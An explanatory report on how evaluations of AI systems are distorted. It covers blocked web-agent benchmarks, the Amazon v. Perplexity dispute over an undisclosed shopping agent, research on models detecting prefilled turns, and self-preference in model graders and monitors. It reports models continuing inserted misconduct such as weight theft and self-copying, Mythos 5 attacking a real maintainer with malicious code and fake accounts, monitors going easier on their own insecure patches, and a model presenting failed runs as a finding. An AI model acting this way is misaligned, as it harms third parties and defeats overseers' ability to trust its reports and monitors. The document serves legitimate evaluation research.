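Live benchmarks have a different problem, which is how to score tasks that a site blocks. WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on real sites, was meant to exclude sites with CAPTCHAs. But *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) reports that several of WebVoyager's sites, including Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary, now sometimes show CAPTCHAs or deny access. Some research teams count blocked tasks as failures, and others do not report blocks at all. Agent-E's score of 73.2% counts them as failures, so it is hard to compare with scores from teams that did not say how they counted them.

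*Back to Basics* (2026) instead removes outdated tasks and those that no agent could complete on the researchers' network, leaving 536 of WebVoyager's 643 tasks. According to the paper, its scores are not comparable with those on the full set. An agent that completed 90% of the 536 tasks would score 75% on all 643 if it failed every removed task.

Testing can also change how sites respond. On a second live benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, *Back to Basics* used a two-minute wait between visits to the same site, because bot checks had become more frequent as the number of requests from one address rose. An agent's score can therefore depend on how many other tests its developers ran that day.

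These figures don't measure how much an agent's score differs between a live site and a copy of it. Live and copied benchmarks usually contain different tasks, so the difference between their scores would reflect task difficulty as well as how the sites react to agents. Running the same agent on the same tasks on a live site and a fresh copy would give a much better estimate.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

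If a customer asks an agent to buy something using her own account, a shop can regard the visitor as either the customer or an outside company's software. Amazon and the AI company Perplexity have been arguing about this in court since November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an optional assistant that can shop for its user. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for the next step.

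Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the Amazon store. Comet's assistant shopped there anyway, without a User-Agent that identified it as AI. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint alleges that Amazon put up a technical barrier in August 2025 and that within 24 hours Perplexity released an update to evade it. Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law.

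Amazon argued that a customer's permission was not enough, because the computers belong to Amazon. It also held Perplexity responsible for what the assistant does, because the assistant acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers. Perplexity replied that the assistant is software with no intentions beyond the user's instructions, like a browser that fills in a customer's address at checkout. It added that its servers never connect to Amazon's. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity also accused Amazon of trying to suppress a competitor that undermines Amazon's advertising and upselling.

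On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents in Amazon's systems and ordered it to destroy the data they had collected. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that she found Amazon had not authorised the access, regardless of what the user had permitted. The appeals court soon put the order on hold, then lifted the order on 4 August.

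Judge Milan Smith (2026), writing for the appeals court in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, concluded that the user is the one who "accesses" Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Perplexity receives screenshots and sends instructions, but on the evidence before the court it does not enter Amazon's servers. The Act is mainly a criminal law, so courts resolve doubts about its meaning against liability. Smith also worried that Amazon's interpretation could make ordinary users criminally liable for helping the assistant gain access.

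The ruling concerns who entered a computer, so it does not establish that an agent counts as its user in general. When the assistant picks one of ten kettles, the assistant is the one choosing, although legally the customer is visiting the shop. Smith left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, or if the facts about how it controls the assistant were different. He also noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service, so the ruling does not require Amazon to treat agents and people alike.

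*Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026) reports that the court refused Amazon's request for reconsideration on 10 September. The dispute then moved on to contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the amended complaint Amazon filed on 21 September, which accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Amazon had also just begun to block Muse, a Meta assistant that, according to Amazon, does not identify itself while browsing. Muse's users now see a notice that access by an unauthorised AI agent violates the conditions "to which our customers have agreed". If courts accept that argument, a customer who buys a kettle from her own account will break her contract if an unauthorised agent clicks the button for her, but not if she clicks it herself.

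## Language models that notice their earlier turns were written by someone else

A language model has much less evidence about who wrote the earlier part of a conversation than a website has about a visitor, whose name, network address and browser it can check. Chat models normally keep no memory between messages. For each reply, the software sends the model the whole conversation so far, marked to show which parts are the user's and which are the model's own. Whoever controls the software can therefore write the model's earlier turns, or the first words of its next one. Text inserted into the model's turns this way is called a prefill.

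Evaluators use prefills to study situations that a model rarely gets into on its own. Suppose a company wants to know whether its model would continue or stop after it had started secretly copying itself to an outside server. If the model starts doing this once in 100,000 tasks, the company needs to run about ten million tasks to observe a hundred cases. With prefills, the company can write the first steps itself, present them to the model as the model's own work, and collect a hundred continuations in an afternoon. Some evaluators also replay transcripts of one model's work and have another model continue from there.

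These tests assume that a model continues from someone else's words as it would from its own. The model here takes the place of the environment, and causal neutrality requires

P(continuation | conversation, the model wrote the earlier turn) = P(continuation | conversation, someone else wrote it).

This always holds if the two texts are identical, because a model computes the probabilities of its next words from the text it receives, leaving aside hidden reasoning that some providers store and send back to it. But evaluators usually need a prefill because they don't have the words the model would have used. They have another writer's version of the same action, and the wording can reveal the writer, as the synthetic voice did in the online lender's calls.

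### Indie games or blockbusters

In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) measured whether models can distinguish their own earlier output from text that someone has inserted or changed. They used 1,527 harmless questions, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters, because a well-trained model may refuse to continue a dangerous transcript whoever wrote it. They asked each question in seven wordings and kept only those that a model answered the same way every time. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, this left 652.

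They then inserted text in three ways:

- **Reasoning:** the beginning of a train of thought, broken off in mid-sentence.
- **Direct answer:** the first 25 or so words of a reply, also broken off.
- **Earlier turn:** a complete reply, after which the user asks for one final answer.

The text argued either for the option the model preferred or for the other one. In the main experiment, the model under test had itself written this text in a separate conversation, where the researchers told it which option to support.

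Resistance means the model's final answer goes against the inserted text. To measure detection, the researchers asked the model afterwards whether someone had inserted any of its earlier text. It had to answer "me" or "not me" without reasoning first.

Opus 4.5 answered "not me" to between 9% and 35% of the insertions that opposed its preference, depending on the method. It never gave that answer about its own untouched replies. For inserted reasoning, the results were as follows (the 24% and 40% follow from other figures in the paper):

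| | Returned to its own preference | Followed the inserted text |
|---|---|---|
| Answered "not me" | 24% | 11% |
| Answered "me" | 25% | 40% |

In a quarter of cases, the model abandoned the inserted argument but still claimed to have written it. With direct answers, the model more often disowned the text but followed it (28% of the time) than resisted it without disowning it (12%). Across eight models and all three methods, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

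Detection also depends on how the researchers ask. They report balanced accuracy, which averages the share of inserted texts and the share of genuine texts that a model identifies correctly, so guessing gives 50%. When they compared questions, Opus 4.5 scored 72% on opposing reasoning with the standard question and 96% when it could think before answering. Accuracy fell under every method when the question did not mention prefill attacks.

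A warning at the start of the conversation raised detection by 24 to 28 percentage points and resistance by 17 to 45. When nothing had been inserted, it also raised the rate at which the model's final answer departed from its own genuine reply from 1% to 12%. The detection rates of 9% to 35% without the warning are therefore a lower bound on what Opus 4.5 can detect, but even the standard question gives the model a hint that an ordinary evaluation would not.

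### What gives the writer away

To separate style from content, Wang and colleagues had other models rephrase the inserted texts without changing the argument. For Opus 4.5, the foreign phrasing multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7, enough to raise a detection rate of 10% to 34%, while arguing against the model's preference multiplied the odds by only 1.7. Arguing against the preference multiplied the odds of resistance by 32, and the phrasing had little or no effect on resistance.

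The other Claude models showed the same pattern, but Google's Gemini 3 Flash did not. Foreign phrasing had no effect on Gemini's detection rate, but an unwelcome argument multiplied its odds of detection by 3.7.

A writer who imitates the model well is hard to notice. When the researchers gave the writer five of the model's real answers to copy, Opus 4.5's detection rates for the three methods fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. But Opus 4.5 denied writing 93% of texts in pirate dialect. The smaller open model Gemma 3 27B denied writing 1% of texts in capital letters but 96% of those in a babyish internet slang. A model that seems unable to recognise text it didn't write may need a larger difference in style, though two of the eight models missed more than 90% of even the babyish texts.

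Some of the clues came from the method. The researchers could not access the hidden reasoning of closed models, so they put the inserted reasoning in the visible reply, between tags. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had disowned such a text, it cited unusual structure 97% of the time, almost always referring to the visible tag. When it disowned a direct answer, it most often cited the voice.

### Transcripts of misconduct

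Safety evaluators care more about whether a model continues serious misconduct than about video games. Wang and colleagues took 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent steals model weights, sabotages research or reads data without permission. They cut each transcript at a point in its last quarter, presented the earlier steps to the tested model as its own, and had another model judge the next step. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did not continue the misconduct in about 94% of cases, compared with about 58% for the much older Claude 3 Haiku. Most models acknowledged the earlier misconduct in fewer than 10% of cases, though Opus 4.5 did so in about 48%.

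The researchers then asked each model who had written the earlier steps. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" 88% of the time. "Not me" was the correct answer in every transcript, but the researchers had no transcripts in which Opus 4.5 had really behaved so badly, so nobody knows how often it would deny its own misconduct. A model that has learned to describe itself as honest might deny any misconduct, including its own. If Opus 4.5 would never deny its own, its balanced accuracy is 94%. If it would do so 88% of the time, its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than guessing.

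The question also mentioned prefill attacks and came after the model had chosen its next step, so the 88% doesn't show that the model was thinking about who wrote the transcript when it decided whether to continue.

### Claiming the work that succeeded

Genuine transcripts are easy to collect for ordinary work, so Wang and colleagues had six models fix software bugs, carry out office tasks and chat. They showed each model its own transcripts and those of others to test whether it could recognise its own. Opus 4.5's balanced accuracy on the bug fixes was 80% with one wording of the question and 52% with another, and it was close to chance on the chats. GPT-5.2 scored 74% on the chats but 41% on the bug fixes with the first wording. Neither model's results suggest a general ability to recognise its own work.

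Some models were also more likely to say they had written a bug fix if it had worked. When shown a successful fix by Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that it had written the transcript and remembered the whole thinking process. If models tend to claim successes and disown failures, that tendency may explain part of the 88% figure for misconduct.

The evaluation software added another clue. It had saved an identifier with each of GPT-5.2's messages, and when the researchers reloaded the transcripts, it appended the identifier to the message as a coded string. People who viewed the transcript did not see the string, but the tested model did, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited it as evidence that someone else had written the message. In the chats, Opus 4.5 attributed 34% of transcripts to another author with the string and 10% without it. In the bug fixes, the difference went slightly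 the other way, but each condition had only 47 transcripts.

### Models rarely mention it

In another experiment, Wang and colleagues gave 14 models the same 198 conversations, sometimes with one of the assistant's turns replaced by another model's text. The models estimated the probability of tampering, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, at 0.80, where 0.5 is chance. But the conversations came from public collections, so the tested model hadn't written the untouched turns either. The score therefore shows that a model can spot a change of writer within a conversation, which is easier than recognising its own writing. Three older OpenAI models scored below 0.5 because they rated the replacements as less likely to have been tampered with than the originals.

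When the user simply asked for help to continue, fewer than 1% of replies from any model mentioned tampering. In one exception, an inserted turn had the assistant boasting about identity theft, and Opus 4.5 replied that it would not actually say such things. An evaluator who searches transcripts for such remarks will find almost none, even when the model could have identified the insertion if asked. An insertion can also affect a reply that doesn't mention it, since models often resist inserted text without disowning it.

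### Less uncertainty after its own words

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for signs of recognition in a model's probabilities instead of its answers. They measured entropy, the uncertainty about the next word (strictly, the next token, which may be part of a word):

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v),

where the sum runs over every possible next word v. Entropy is 0 if the model is certain and 0.69 if two words are equally likely.

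Five models answered the same 20 prompts, and each model then processed all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. If one model's text were simply more predictable, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. The gap was absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 in those with about 70 billion. For scale, removing a quarter of the words from a set of equally likely words lowers entropy by about 0.3.

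The gap also depends on training. The open model OLMo-3, which is available at several stages of its development, showed no gap after its initial training on general text. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, the gap appeared, but only for text in the assistant's turn. Training on preferences between pairs of answers extended it to text elsewhere, and reinforcement learning widened it. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training use text that the model did not produce during that training, so a model can acquire the effect without practising on its own output.

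Part of the explanation is surprise. The surprise of a word w is S = −log p(w), which is large if the model thought the word unlikely. When a model samples its own text in the standard way, average surprise equals entropy. Another writer's text usually contains more words that the model did not expect. To see what surprise does, the researchers kept a context fixed, added one word, and varied how likely that word was. The entropy H′ after the word roughly followed a straight line:

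(H′ − H)/H ≈ a × (S − H)/H + β.

An unexpected word raises uncertainty about the next one. The slope a was similar in all conditions, but β was near zero for ordinary web text and strongly negative in chats, so in a chat, uncertainty falls even after a word that is exactly as surprising as expected. Entropy also rose when the researchers pushed the model's internal activity towards the pattern for high surprise, and fell when they pushed it towards the pattern for low surprise. This is better evidence of causation than the linear relationship alone.

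Asvin G. and Lindsey do not establish how surprise produces this change or what else contributes to it. They used simple prompts, ran some experiments on only one model, and did not test any of the most capable models.

### A separate check when someone asks

A model can also notice that an answer departs from what it had planned. The chat-trained version of Llama 3.1 70B tends to settle on a food before it starts writing when asked to think of one and explain why it is interesting. When the researchers began its answer with "Haggis is", the model was more uncertain about its later words than when the same opening followed a request to describe haggis. The version without chat training showed the reverse, perhaps because the opening narrowed its choices.

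Asvin G. and Lindsey then had the model report whether someone else had written the start of its answer (a prefill). In five subjects where short prefills reliably triggered detection, the model gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%. A model stores internal values while processing a question and uses them later. The researchers replaced the values stored for the open question with those for the specific one, such as the request to describe haggis, and left the answer unchanged. The probability of "prefilled" fell below 1% in four subjects and to 16% in the fifth. When the model had answered the open question without a prefill, the same replacement could make it falsely report one in all eight subjects they tried.

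The replacement worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the verdict. The model therefore seems to compare the text with its plan only when it has to give the verdict. The researchers also split the replacement into two parts. The part that matched the model's representations of surprise and entropy left the verdict unchanged, and the rest reproduced the full effect.

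This would help explain why detection and resistance are so weakly related in Wang and colleagues' tests. Inserted text can change a model's next words through one process, while the model's answer about who wrote the text comes from another. The link is tentative because the two groups studied different models.

### Noticing, or returning to a preference

A model may resist an inserted argument without recognizing that someone else wrote it. If it prefers indie games, it may return to that preference after any argument for blockbusters, even one it wrote itself. Much of the evidence fits this explanation. All eight models were more likely to resist when the argument went against their preference, including four that almost never detected an insertion. Opus 4.5 resisted more when it had preferred an option more consistently beforehand, but its detection rate stayed about the same.

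Wang and colleagues repeated the test with questions about ethics and about traits such as seeking power. Opus 4.5's resistance to inserted reasoning rose from 49% to 87%, while its balanced accuracy at detection fell from 67% to 53%. In the 493 continuations where it resisted, it almost never attributed the inserted text to someone else. It blamed a leading question or said it had overthought its previous answer. With a harmless question, it had similarly invented a motive for an answer it never gave. After an inserted turn praised manicured lawns, it switched to wildflower gardens and explained that its first answer had leaned towards what people conventionally value.

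The warning about prefills raised resistance by up to 45 points, which is the best evidence that models resist because they notice the text isn't theirs. But the warning also told the model to refuse to be steered by such text, so it may have changed what the model tried to do as well as what it noticed. Stable preferences probably explain most of the resistance in these experiments.

That would be encouraging for evaluators if it also held after a model's own lapses, since they want to find models that return to good behavior. The experiments can't show whether it does, because the researchers kept only questions that a model always answered the same way. The model never gave the opposite answer itself, so they had nothing to compare with an inserted one.

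A model's own decision to steal data is also evidence that something in the conversation or its training led it to do so, just as the expert's choice of box was evidence of what she knew. That cause may still be present at the next step. An inserted theft had no such cause, so the model may stop because nothing led it to steal in the first place. This is a selection effect, and it would remain even if the model never noticed the insertion.

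### How a less safe model can score better

An invented example shows how a model's safety score can be distorted when the model notices that someone else wrote its earlier turns. Two models each receive transcripts of misconduct that someone else wrote. Model A never notices, while Model B treats 60% of the transcripts as someone else's writing and continues the misconduct in only 5% of those.

| | Model A | Model B |
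|---|---|---|
| Continues misconduct that it began itself | 20% | 40% |
| Treats an inserted transcript as foreign | 0% | 60% |
| Continues in the test | 20% | 0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 5% = 19% |

Model B looks slightly safer, although it is twice as likely to continue after a lapse of its own. The error is likely to grow as models get better at recognising their own text. In Wang and colleagues' test, a model's release date predicted how often it refused to continue misconduct better than its size did. Better safety training could explain this, but so could better detection of prefills or of evaluations. (A model that notices edits might also learn how people supervise it when an oversight scheme rewrites its outputs.)

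Recognition can also make a model look worse. If a model concludes that a transcript is invented, it may treat the whole exchange as fiction and play along. Wang and colleagues suspect that very odd styles, such as pirate dialect, can draw models into role-play. A test that rewards confession could also penalise a model that doesn't confess because it recognises that it didn't write the earlier turns. Greater uncertainty after text the model didn't write could make misconduct more or less likely. A model that would almost certainly stop after its own first step becomes more likely to continue the misconduct, while one that would almost certainly continue becomes more likely to stop.

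A model that fails to notice a prefill can look dangerous for another reason. Anthropic found that once Claude Opus 4 believed it had begun to copy itself out of the company's control, it would generally continue. The company described this as the model deferring too much to a past instance of itself. Such a result helps predict what a model does after a first step, but the overall risk also depends on how often the model takes that step. If it begins once in 100,000 tasks and then continues 40% of the time, it carries on with the misconduct in four tasks per million.

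Anthropic found Claude Sonnet 5 slightly more susceptible to prefills than Sonnet 4.6, meaning that it goes along with inserted text slightly more readily. Susceptibility doesn't measure detection, so this result doesn't show whether Sonnet 5 is better or worse at noticing that text was inserted.

### Replaying an attack from a summary

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (October 2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues replayed a real incident from July. During a hacking test by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a software project whose maintainer had no part in the test. It had also created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code.

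Long tasks produce more text than a model can handle at once, so the software sometimes replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. The researchers took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the code, made up to 16 edits that added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue with simulated tools. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16 edits. When asked separately, it increasingly answered that an attack would harm a real person. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

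In these replays, Mythos 5 resumed from an edited summary of its own work rather than from another model's raw turns. The six other models appear to have received the same summary, and so to have continued Mythos 5's plan as if it were their own. A summary probably reveals less about who wrote the earlier turns than a full transcript does, because it removes most of the original wording. But it keeps the plan and the choice of target, and editing can leave its own traces. In one sample, Mythos 5 dwelt in its reasoning on contradictory statements in the summary.

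Comparisons between the models therefore mix how willing each is to attack with how it responds to a plan it did not make. Opus 5.5, for example, never continued the attack. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it was more aware that it might be in an alignment evaluation. It may also have been less inclined to finish another model's work, or simply safer. Wang and colleagues' tests don't help distinguish between these explanations, since they included no model newer than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2.

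This problem has less effect on the gap between what a model answered and what it did, because the question and the task started from the same kind of edited summary. Six of the seven models often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The size of the gap still depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap in three models: Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

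## Model graders that go easier on what seems to be their own work

Many systems ask a model to judge its earlier turns as well as continue them. A coding agent may write a change to a program (a patch) and then review it before anyone merges it. An assistant that can send emails may rate the risk of a message it has just sent. The reviewer can also be a separate monitor that examines what other models or people did. Developers who rely on such ratings usually assume that the reviewer is neutral:

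P(rating | action, the reviewer took it) = P(rating | action, someone else took it).

A language model can tell that an action was its own only from a statement in the prompt, the action's place in the conversation, or the action's wording.

### The same patch in two places

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested the effect of place. They asked ten models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, to rate actions in three formats:

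- **Fresh context:** the user presents the action in a new conversation and asks for a rating.
- **Previous turn:** the action appears in the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- **Same turn:** the model produces the action and rates it in a single reply.

A model shows self-attribution bias if it rates an action more favourably when the action appears in its own turn than when a user presents it in a fresh context.

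In one task, models wrote patches for real software bugs and rated how likely each patch was to be correct. The projects' own tests showed which patches worked. In a fresh context, a working patch received a higher rating than a faulty one in 99% of pairs. The figure fell to 92% in the previous-turn format and 89% in the same-turn format, because ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. The models were rating their own patches in every format, so trouble spotting their own mistakes can't explain the drop. Because 99% is very high for judging code without running it, the faulty patches were probably easy to spot, and the size of the drop could differ for subtler bugs.

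When the patches came from another model, the figure stayed at 99% in both self-attributing formats. The paper's text and the caption of its graph differ on which model did the rating. According to the caption, GPT-5 rated its own patches and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's, in which case part of the difference could come from using two different monitors. But comparisons across many pairs of models support the main claim, since the format generally changed ratings most when a model was rating its own patches.

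In a second coding task, Khullar and colleagues hid instructions in a program's comments, where they looked like notes from a maintainer. The instructions told the model to write insecure code, and the researchers kept only the patches that followed them. In one setting, a monitor was five times as likely to approve such a patch if the format implied that the monitor had written it.

The largest shifts came from an email simulation in which models could leak confidential documents. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context and 0 when the leak was in its own turn. Such reversals were uncommon, but opposite ones were five to ten times rarer. In a related set of computer tasks, the researchers left out cases where the model denied taking the harmful action, so the reported ratings come only from cases where it accepted the premise. In some of the excluded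 cases, the model may have noticed that it hadn't written the earlier turn, as models sometimes do.

Placement in the model's own turn has a less predictable effect by itself. When the ten models rated the harmfulness of essays they had not written, seven were harsher on average if the essay was in their own turn. Gemma 3 27B was harsher by 2.4 points out of 10. But *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports that models forced to click on a phishing link rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

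Khullar and colleagues note that people also defend choices after making them. In their multiple-choice tests, a model rated every option, picked one, then rated them all again. Its rating of the option it had picked tended to rise. Letting the model reason more before rating did not consistently reduce the bias.

The result also matters for a more serious worry, that a model might deliberately cover for its own copies when it monitors them. These models probably weren't doing so, but deliberate and unintended leniency look much the same from outside, so a monitor's leniency toward its own actions is weak evidence of collusion.

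### What happens when the prompt names the author

Telling a model who wrote the code had little effect on its ratings in the security task. Khullar and colleagues presented the same insecure patches in a fresh context and either told the model that it had written them, told it that another model had, or said nothing about who wrote them. Each model's average ratings across these conditions usually differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale.

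Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, did find that such statements had an effect. They gave a pool of 200 one-sentence ideas for events, characters, settings and styles to ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Each model repeatedly picked the 20 it considered most useful for a story. The models then rated these selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

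To test the effect of labels, the researchers paired selections that a judge had rated almost equally when they were unlabeled. They then described each one as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", regardless of who had made it.

| Who made the selection | Average rating, labelled as the judge's own | Average rating, labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
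| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

All ten judges gave higher ratings to work labeled as their own. The label raised ratings by about 0.4 points, and the true author made almost no difference.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. A difference of 0.42 points is 7% of the range on a 1-to-7 scale, while half a point is 5% of the range on a 0-to-10 scale. Khullar and colleagues call their differences small because moving the patch into the model's own turn had a much larger effect. The merits of a story idea are also a matter of taste, so a label can influence its rating more than it can influence the rating of code with a security flaw that the judge can find.

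### Recognising one's own text and preferring it

Research on self-attribution bias compares two ratings of the same action, while an older line of research compares a judge's ratings of different texts. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) defined self-preference as rating one's own text higher than other texts that human readers consider equally good. They asked whether a judge prefers its own text because it recognises it.

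All three models tested, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, identified their own text more often than chance. The researchers then trained models to get better or worse at this, and self-preference rose and fell roughly linearly with the ability. They also trained models on other properties of the text to check that training in general was not responsible.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) objects that this evidence is correlational. A model may simply write in a style it considers good, and so prefer any text in that style, whoever wrote it. The objection is only partly fair, because Panickssery and colleagues did change the models' ability to recognise their own text. But a model that learns to recognise its own text has to learn what is distinctive about its style. This could also strengthen its preference for that style, so the experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations.

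Whether a judge favors a style or favors text it attributes to itself matters for causal neutrality. If it favors a style, a human who writes in that style gets the same bonus, so there is no actor effect. The AI scores higher because its texts differ from the human's, which is closer to a selection effect. If the judge favors text it attributes to itself, the same text gets a lower rating when the judge attributes it to someone else.

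### Controls for quality and familiarity

A judge may also prefer its own answers because they are better. Chae and colleagues cite evidence that stronger models favour themselves more, but that much of this preference reflects better answers. Comparing only wrong answers does not solve the problem, because a judge that can't answer a question may also be unable to tell which answers are wrong.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes measuring self-preference by comparing how often a judge votes for its own wrong answer with how often it votes for a wrong answer from a model of similar ability. Suppose a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one 40% of the time, and the other model's wrong answer 35% of the time. Only the difference of 5 percentage points counts as self-preference, and the rest reflects how hard the questions were. By this measure, only 51% of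 earlier findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

A judge might also give higher ratings to text it finds predictable, and its own text is usually the most predictable to it. Researchers measure predictability with perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared outputs in the quarter with the lowest perplexity for each judge. The self-preference ratio, where 1 means no self-preference, was still 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for health questions. Predictability therefore does not explain all of the leniency towards a judge's own code, though the judge's outputs may still have been the most predictable ones within that quarter.

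Results from the same work are consistent with the link to recognition. The ratio was 1.88 for code that the judge correctly identified as its own, higher than for its own code that it failed to recognise. Again, a judge may most easily recognise the outputs most typical of its style, so a preference for that style could produce the same pattern.

The story selections in Chae and colleagues' study remove style as a factor, because every selection uses sentences from the same pool. The choices still differed between models. In 51% of cases, a simple classifier correctly identified which of the ten models made a selection, compared with 10% by chance. When the selections were unlabelled, seven judges rated their own higher on average. Most of this difference reflected quality, since Kimi K2.6, which favoured itself by 1.09 points, also received some of the highest ratings from nearly every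 other judge.

Across eight of the ten judges, the average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for quality and how harshly each judge graded. The other two judges gave nearly every selection the same ratings. Including them raised the average to 0.18 points, but an analysis of all ten that let the effect vary by judge found no significant average preference. Self-preference varied widely between judges, so a company that uses one judge can't rely on the average.

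Wording therefore seems to explain much of the preference found in other studies. A real preference remains in some tasks, but it is smaller than the first reports suggested. Researchers have not settled whether models favor their own work because they recognize it or because it suits their taste.

### A monitor that passes its test

Developers often test a monitor on a fixed set of actions by other models or by people. This is convenient because everyone can agree beforehand which actions are dangerous. But if the monitor will later rate its own actions in the same conversation, the test misses self-attribution bias.

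Suppose a monitor's risk ratings of other models' dangerous actions follow a bell curve with an average of 7.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The developers block every action rated 6 or higher, which catches 93% of these actions. In use, the monitor rates its own dangerous actions 1.5 points lower, so their average rating is 6 and it catches only half of them. Out of every 1,000, it misses 500 instead of 67.

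Lowering the threshold to 4.5 would bring the figure back to 93%. But the developers would have to know about the bias first, and they would also block more harmless actions unless the ratings of those actions had fallen too. Khullar and colleagues found the bias was stronger for worse actions, so a single correction to the threshold is unlikely to restore the monitor's performance.

### A grader that rewards its own style

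Developers also use model graders to score answers during training, so a grader's preference for its own style can change what the trained model learns. Suppose a model can explain something in plain language, with an average quality of 7.0, or in the grader's own style, with an average quality of 6.8. The grader adds 0.4 points for its own style, so those answers score 7.2. Training favours that style, and the reported score rises from 7.0 to 7.2 while quality falls to 6.8.

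If all the candidate answers resemble the grader's style equally, the bias raises each score by the same amount and doesn't affect which one wins. A model that grades its own work in the same conversation can still learn less, because the bias inflates ratings of bad work more than those of good work. If a working patch gets a 9 and the bias raises a faulty one from 3 to 5, the reward for fixing the fault shrinks from 6 points to 4.

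### Models that preferred their own work to better human work

A model grader can also make AI look better in comparisons with people. In November 2026, the research group Epoch AI published a test of six models on its own staff's work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models also preferred their own output to better human work.

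Work from an earlier round had flaws that such models might overlook. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 made a cluttered chart despite receiving many examples of Epoch's graphics style, while one of Epoch's designers made a clean, simple one. GPT-6 Astra ran an experiment with an answer-length limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the tested models.

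A model with poor taste in charts would both draw a cluttered chart and prefer it to the designer's, so Epoch's finding could arise even if the model didn't recognise its own chart. The finding also depends on Epoch's view of which work was better, and a house style is partly a matter of taste. But the cause makes little difference to anyone who planned to replace Epoch's human graders with a model.

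Suppose a company compares 100 pairs of reports, each with one by a human and one by an AI, and the human's report is better in 60 of them. The model grader wrongly picks the AI's report in 30% of those 60 pairs and correctly picks it in the other 40. The AI then wins 58 comparisons instead of 40, so it wrongly appears to write better reports than the humans.

Self-preference can affect people who never see the comparison, such as job applicants. Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) quotes the abstract of a hiring experiment in which models preferred résumés they had generated to those written by humans or other models. The bias against human-written résumés was particularly large, with self-preference between 68% and 88% across major models, even after controls for content quality.

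Labelling work by author can push the result the other way. Chae and colleagues cite a study in which model judges most favoured work labelled as an expert's, followed by a human's, a language model's and an unknown author's. Model judges may therefore favour people when the work is labelled and the AI when it isn't.

### What the remedies achieved

Moving the action to a fresh context is the best-supported remedy for self-attribution bias. In the patch experiment, it raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 89% or 92% to 99%. It takes more compute, because the model has to process the material again instead of reusing its work on the existing conversation. Khullar and colleagues tested only short, simple tasks, so the gain in long agent sessions is unknown. A fresh context also doesn't change the action's wording, so the model may still favor its own style.

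Asking the judge to be fair, for example by telling it to judge objectively, had much less effect and changed ratings in a fresh context only slightly.

Hiding the author's name is easy but may do little to reduce the bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model judge ranked its own answers to medical questions higher than outside judges did, even after the researchers allowed for the order of the answers and how generous each judge was. Revealing the models' names reduced the bias slightly, by about 8%. This seems to conflict with the effect of the "own" label on story selections, but a model may connect its product name with itself less readily than the words "your own".

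A detailed scoring guide doesn't remove the preference either. The medical judges' bias was no weaker without the guide, and the judges in the work on programming and health questions showed self-preference even though they followed explicit criteria.

A different model is a better choice for reviewing an agent's actions, since self-attribution bias was usually much weaker for other models' work. The reviewer should preferably come from another developer, because judges also favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this preference after separating bias from real differences in quality. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests for it without letting any model judge its own output, because a strong preference for itself could be mistaken for family preference. It also cites evidence that judges favour models that behave similarly, so choosing another developer's model doesn't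 guarantee an unbiased judge. Human graders can be biased too, since some mark work down when they learn that an AI was involved.
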